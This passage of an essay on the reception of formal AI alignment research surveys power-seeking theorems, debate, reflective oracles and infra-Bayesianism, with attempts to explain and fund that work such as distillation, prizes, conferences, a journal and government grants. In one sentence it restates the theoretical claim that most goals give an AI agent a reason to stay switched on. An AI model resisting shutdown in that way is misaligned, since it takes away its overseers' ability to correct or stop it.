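| Power-seeking theorems | Only for small problems | Yes | No | Reinforcement learning |
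| Debate | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Complexity theory |
| Reflective oracles | No | Yes | No | Game theory |

The local learning coefficient is the best evidence that a computable number helps a formal result gain an audience. Watanabe had defined the original coefficient by 2001, but it became much more useful for studying large networks once people could estimate it. The other cases show that a result can spread without such a number. Few people who cite the power-seeking theorems have ever calculated the power of a state, and debate attracted interest years before anyone counted how many bits the judge had to read.

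Some formal results that gained an audience are easy to repeat because they can be stated briefly without mathematics. Examples are the claims that most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on, and that a debate can help a judge decide a question too hard to answer alone. The learning coefficient gained an audience even though a simple explanation of it requires volumes and exponents. Reflective oracles were taken up by few people for years, although the claim that agents can consistently predict each other even when each is modelling the other is short and interesting. Short claims are also easier to repeat without their conditions, which is part of what went wrong with the power-seeking theorems.

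Perhaps theorems draw more attention when their authors also run experiments. This fits debate and the learning coefficient, but not the paper by Turner and colleagues, who trained no agents for it. Christiano, who co-invented reflective oracles in 2015, and Leike both went on to do prominent experimental work, but it was on other subjects and so drew little attention to reflective oracles.

All four cases are consistent with the idea that a result needs an existing academic field, since each started from a problem or model that other researchers already used. But reflective oracles show that this isn't enough. Leike and colleagues included a small table translating reinforcement learning terms into game theory terms, and they still had to wait for an audience. As with Gallager's codes, the successes alone don't show how many similar results failed.

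In each case, people also had a use for the result. Writers on AI risk wanted firmer support for an old argument, researchers studying training wanted a better measure of complexity, and people building powerful models wanted a way to check answers they couldn't judge alone. This resembles Roth's experience with clients, but the explanation is a little too easy to give afterwards, because anything people use must have been useful to someone. It would be a better explanation if it helped theorists name the likely users in advance.

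Reflective oracles provide a partial test of why formal results gain an audience, because their main users arrived so late. The Google team had run into a problem that required agents to predict one another, and reflective oracles already offered a solution. Clearer writing probably wasn't the reason, since the team did most of its work before Wyeth's more complete and readable paper came out.

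## Attempts to get formal work read and used

People have tried to get formal alignment research more readers by rewriting difficult theories, offering prizes for explanations, running conferences, starting a journal and paying mathematicians to join in. AI systems have also recently become good enough at mathematics to do some of the work. Infra-Bayesianism is the best test of whether explanation helps, since it has probably had more explainers than any other theory in the field.

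### Research debt

*Research Debt* (2017), by Chris Olah and Shan Carter, compares learning a subject to climbing a mountain. Each new researcher struggles to the top and adds a few stones, so the next has slightly further to climb. *Distillation and research debt* defines the debt as the complexity that builds up when nobody has explained the research well, for example because of undigested ideas or bad notation. Distillation reduces this debt by rewriting difficult results so that more people can understand and use them.

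In April 2022 John Wentworth published "Call For Distillers", which asked people to specialise in distilling research, independently or as part of a research team. Wentworth had needed about two months to turn the rough mathematics of "Abstractions as Redundant Information" into a post, and still didn't think the explanation was very good. Posts that link to "Call For Distillers" include a distillation contest for students and the 174-point "Finite Factored Sets in Pictures", which uses illustrations to explain a theory by Scott Garrabrant. "Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)" describes a study group that its organisers had started planning, at first as a course, around the time of Wentworth's post.

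A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought some of the distillations that followed were great but many were mediocre, and had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* had predicted something like this, arguing that encouragement and money would mostly produce poor explanations because hardly anyone can reliably write good ones. It recommended that people study what makes an explanation work. Wentworth broadly agreed, replying that the call had taken little effort to write but hadn't addressed the main bottleneck. Another researcher said that most distillations on the forum, including many of their own, had taught the writer something but were useless to almost everyone else.

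A bad explanation of a theory disappoints readers, but that matters less when only three people fully understand the theory. If the writer comes to understand it fully by writing the explanation, that helps the theory more than a good explanation that a hundred people enjoy and forget.

### Explaining infra-Bayesianism

Six of the main attempts to explain the theory are listed below, with scores and comment counts mostly from the forum's *Infra-Bayesianism* page.

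| Attempt | Date | Known cost | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Shimi's summary | January 2021 | Not stated | 61 | 0 |
| Daniel Filan's interview with Kosoy | March 2021 | Not stated | 35 | 12 |
| Exercise sheet | September 2022 | Not stated | 62 | 10 |
| Video series | September 2022 | About 720 hours | 140 | 6 |
| David Matolcsi's non-technical explanation | April 2023 | $1,110 in prize money | About 70 | 14 |
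| First post of Brittany Gelb's introduction | May 2025 | Not stated | 57 | 3 |

*Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) tried to connect the informal ideas of infra-Bayesianism to its formal results. It explains that much of the advanced mathematics is there to handle infinitely many possible outcomes. If there are only finitely many, a measure is just a list of numbers and linear algebra is enough. Shimi still expected a careful reading to take between two hours and a whole afternoon, and nobody left a comment.

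The interview by Filan (2021) has a lower score but a clearer effect. Rohin Shah had been unable to summarise the sequence for a newsletter on alignment research, and credited the interview with making that possible. Shah's draft also questioned the theory's central rule, asking why an agent should plan for the worst case when planning for the best case might give similar results. Kosoy answered that only worst-case planning gives the agent a guaranteed minimum, and corrected Shah's account of what was new in the theory. The interview therefore led an experienced researcher from outside the project to examine its foundations in public, a kind of engagement that formal work usually lacks.

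Kosoy's co-author Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, thought people could learn only so much by reading, and wrote *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, a sheet of exercises that lead readers to invent the basic theory themselves. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen improved the sheet, and Viktoria Malyasova was prominent among its testers. Readers replied with corrections, a neater proof of one result and worked solutions, including a complete set on someone's blog. They had clearly done the mathematics, so ten comments here show more engagement than ten under an essay. But the sheet covers only the early part of the theory, and the forum's list has no Part 2. Diffractor had found it hard to judge the difficulty of the exercises, because that required feedback from people willing to work through all of them. When a theory has few readers, it is therefore also harder to improve the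 material that might attract more.

Parker and Garrod's video series has the highest score of the six. They and their collaborators spent about 400 hours learning the theory and 320 hours writing, filming and editing. The eleven videos begin with ordinary probability and end with interviews. The makers expected their video about Kosoy's PreDCA proposal to be partly out of date by the time people watched it, because Kosoy was still changing the proposal. Explanations of unfinished research commonly have this problem, and someone has to keep updating them.

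The explainer *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) illustrates infra-Bayesianism's update rule with a person looking for a phone in a dark room. It ends with the writer unsure what the theory means for AI safety and ready to move on, because "timelines are short and there is a lot out there to explore".

### A prize and a job

In March 2023 Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. *$500 Bounty/Contest* says that this probably wouldn't cover the effort of doing it well. Other people added $980. According to *Result Of The Bounty/Contest To Explain Infra-Bayes*, no entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. Matolcsi received 75% of the money for an explanation that used no mathematics. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation so far and the only introduction to use a substantially different language from the original.

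The $1,110 prize was a bargain for Matolcsi's writing on the theory, but only because Matolcsi had already spent three months learning it from Kosoy. The prize would hardly have been enough to pay a newcomer to learn the theory first. One reader of Abram Demski's 2022 job advertisement for an explainer had guessed that a task of a few hundred hours might need $50,000 to $100,000.

Someone was hired through Demski's advertisement and produced some work, according to a one-word reply beneath it that doesn't name the person. Gelb's introduction may have come from this hire, since MIRI commissioned it. Gelb later continued the work at CORAL, a small research group where Kosoy is principal scientist.

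### Did better writing bring more readers?

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* fixes several of the problems that had driven readers away. It has a separate part on reinforcement learning for readers who need it. It then uses only the simplest kind of hypothesis, the crisp set, until the fifth and last part, where Newcomb's problem requires something more general. The original sequence introduced the general objects almost immediately.

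Gelb also starts with a failure anyone can check. A learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and predicts the next toss with Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. But the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After seven tosses the learner has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. After fifteen tosses it gives tails 11/17, just before sixteen heads. The learner never improves, because the true pattern isn't among the possibilities it considers.

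One reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb's opening post, called it the best explanation of the subject they had seen. Another raised a good objection to Gelb's argument that an agent can't model a world more complex than itself. This reader imagined a learner trying to find out which of two rules someone uses to label networks of points. One rule gives the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between its points. Both are very hard to compute in general. But if the learner asks about a network of n points that are all linked, the first rule gives n and the second gives 1, so it can identify the rule without being able to compute either in general. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that any set of hypotheses people could write down and an agent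 could learn is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe. The objector understood the argument well enough to find its weak point, which is good evidence that the post explained it well.

The forum's figures show no sign of a larger audience, however. The two technical chapters that followed the original introduction in 2020 have an average score of 31.5, and the four main posts that followed Gelb's opening average 31.75. Average comments fell from 13.5 to 2.5. The comparison is rough, because the theory was no longer new in 2025 and clear writing may prompt fewer questions. Still, if confusing presentation had been the main thing keeping readers away, we would expect a noticeable rise.

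New contributors are a better measure than votes. Until Demski's advertisement in March 2022, Kosoy and Appel had written every post in the forum's list that developed the theory. Since then, at least four other people have posted technical work on it:

- Matolcsi compared its performance guarantees with those of classical learning theory.
- A writer called Yegreg applied it to quantum mechanics.
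- A writer called hannagabor applied it to haggling.
- Marcus Ogren worked on the restriction that had led to Matolcsi's example of torment and ice cream.

That is real growth for such a small subject, but the explanations may have contributed little to it. Matolcsi learned the theory in a fellowship with Kosoy, and Yegreg's first post came from a research sprint at MATS. Both had people who could answer their questions, which no written introduction provides. Malyasova's case is slightly better evidence that the exercises helped. Malyasova helped test them in 2022 and posted a related piece on population games six months later, but had already written about a theorem in this area before they came out. According to the 2025 count, Kosoy's whole research agenda still had only three full-time staff.

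Kosoy and Appel's theory also appeared in two arXiv papers, one on bandits in 2024 and one on decision-making in 2025. A reader of the exercise sheet had asked for something like this, arguing that citable work would attract more researchers. Learning theorists can now find the results without visiting the forum, which makes outside follow-up more plausible, though forum votes can't measure it.

### ILIAD and its proceedings

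Theorists have also tried to bring readers together. About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in Berkeley in 2024. The organisers planned for more than 100 at each of the next two and offered free tickets in 2025. The third, scheduled for August 2026, kept the format in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. Iliad has since become an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. In 2026 it ran an intensive course and, according to Gietelink Oldenziel, planned to start three more groups of fellows before the end of the year. If mentoring is what produced new contributors to infra-Bayesianism, these programmes may do more for formal research than the conferences do.

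The first conference also published nine papers as proceedings, a respectable number compared with the 27 agent foundations papers at the big machine-learning conferences, though not all nine were necessarily on agent foundations. The organisers had mainly worried about getting too few submissions, but they got enough. Reviewing went badly because they assigned each author two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The issue took more than eight months to produce.

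For its second issue, *An Alignment Journal* offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. It offered another $100 for a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of a paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. This resembles the quick, reliable verdict a busy reader wants before deciding whether to study a theorem. The total was about $850 a paper. The journal reports that initial reviews arrived promptly, though the conference deadline may have helped as much as the money, and that later replies to authors were slow.

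### A journal for theorems

The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its senior editors include Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory. Paul Christiano is an adviser. A pooled donor fund paid for the first year, with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research.

Its rules suit formal work unusually well. A paper's claim should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted, and the first example in the rules is a theorem. Editors will reject benchmark papers without review. They welcome failed attempts at formalisation if the author can explain the failure, which would let people who leave a hard problem pass on what they learned. They will also accept good syntheses with no new results, so a distiller could get a proper publication for the work.

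*An Alignment Journal* points out that individual reviewers get too little out of reviewing, so the journal's founders proposed paying them roughly $500 to $2,000 a review, or about $3,000 a paper. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page and doubles that for an excellent review. It then adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

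That scale would work less well for the most formal papers because it doesn't count appendices. The main text of the logical induction paper is about 78 pages long, so a reviewer would earn $1,660 for an ordinary review, but nearly all the proofs are in the appendices. A reviewer who spent 100 hours checking them would earn less than $17 an hour. The founders expected to need special rules for such cases. They also noted that most government researchers, including those at the UK's AI Security Institute, couldn't accept the money.

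Evidence so far suggests that theorists will submit papers and that paid reviewers will read them. Publication may plausibly bring more follow-up, and a reviewer abstract should at least help people choose what to read. But a paper can pass a careful review and still have no readers beyond its reviewers.

### The Alignment Project

The largest sum comes from the British government. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. When AISI announced the first 60 grants, it added £12 million from new and existing supporters, bringing the total to £27 million. This money is for alignment research in general, so not all of it will fund formal work.

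The project does ask for theorems, however. UK AISI's learning theory page includes a problem taken directly from Kosoy's agenda. The task is to find a way to write down hypotheses that favours simple ones and lets an agent both plan and learn in reasonable time, so that proofs could apply to systems that run on real hardware. The page cites two of Kosoy's proposals as possible starting points. This is one of the clearest signs that anyone outside the small group around infra-Bayesianism has found its questions useful.

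The page also differs from Gelb's explanation. It presents a problem, a reason a developer might care about it, and some reading, so a learning theorist can start without first accepting Kosoy's whole view of AI. Complexity theorists came to debate in much the same way, through a problem they already knew how to work on. Sixty grants show that researchers respond to money and clear problems, but they don't show whether AI developers will use the resulting theorems. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, was still discussing how theorists could make their work more useful to people who run experiments.

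### Proofs from AI systems

AI systems can now prove hard theorems and turn very long human proofs into versions that a computer can check. This greatly reduces the work of finding and checking proofs. A referee who trusts the checking program no longer has to spend weeks on the appendices and can concentrate on what the theorem means.

AI can also help with ordinary reviewing. Refine, a commercial service, produces a report on a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50, while the Alignment Journal's founders were willing to spend roughly $3,000 on human reviewers. The journal plans to show reviewers such a report only after they submit their own first review, so that it doesn't influence them. The founders have also had promising results from asking language models to suggest reviewers. A good suggestion might have led Kosoy and Appel to an economist who knew the 1993 update rule.

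Deciding whether the definitions fit the world is harder to automate. Matolcsi objected that under infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent could accept ages of torment in exchange for an ice cream. A proof checker wouldn't have flagged this, because it follows correctly from the definitions. An AI system could probably have found the same consequence if asked to look for strange ones. But a person would still have had to decide whether the consequence was acceptable and, if not, whether to repair or abandon the theory.

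Making proofs easier to produce could also leave each theorem with fewer readers. Suppose 40 people can follow formal alignment research and each has time to study two papers a year. If theorists write 20 papers a year, each paper gets four careful readers on average, but if AI helps them write 200, most papers get none.

AI explanations might get more formal work read by reducing the time it takes to understand. A theorem with a 10% chance of saving a reader 100 hours saves 10 hours on average, so it isn't worth 20 hours of study, but it would be if a good AI tutor cut that to five. If proofs become easy to produce and unimportant theorems fill the forum, however, the chance might fall to 3%, and even five hours would be too much. Checking papers for correctness would then help readers less than the journal's other requirement, that each paper be the most valuable thing for at least some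 researchers to read now.

The most direct attempt to do formal alignment research this way is at Resolution, the nonprofit that Gillen's agent foundations team joined. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, co-founded Resolution. Demski and Garrabrant have spent years deciding which definitions are worth proving things about, so the team is well placed to test how much of that deciding AI can help with.
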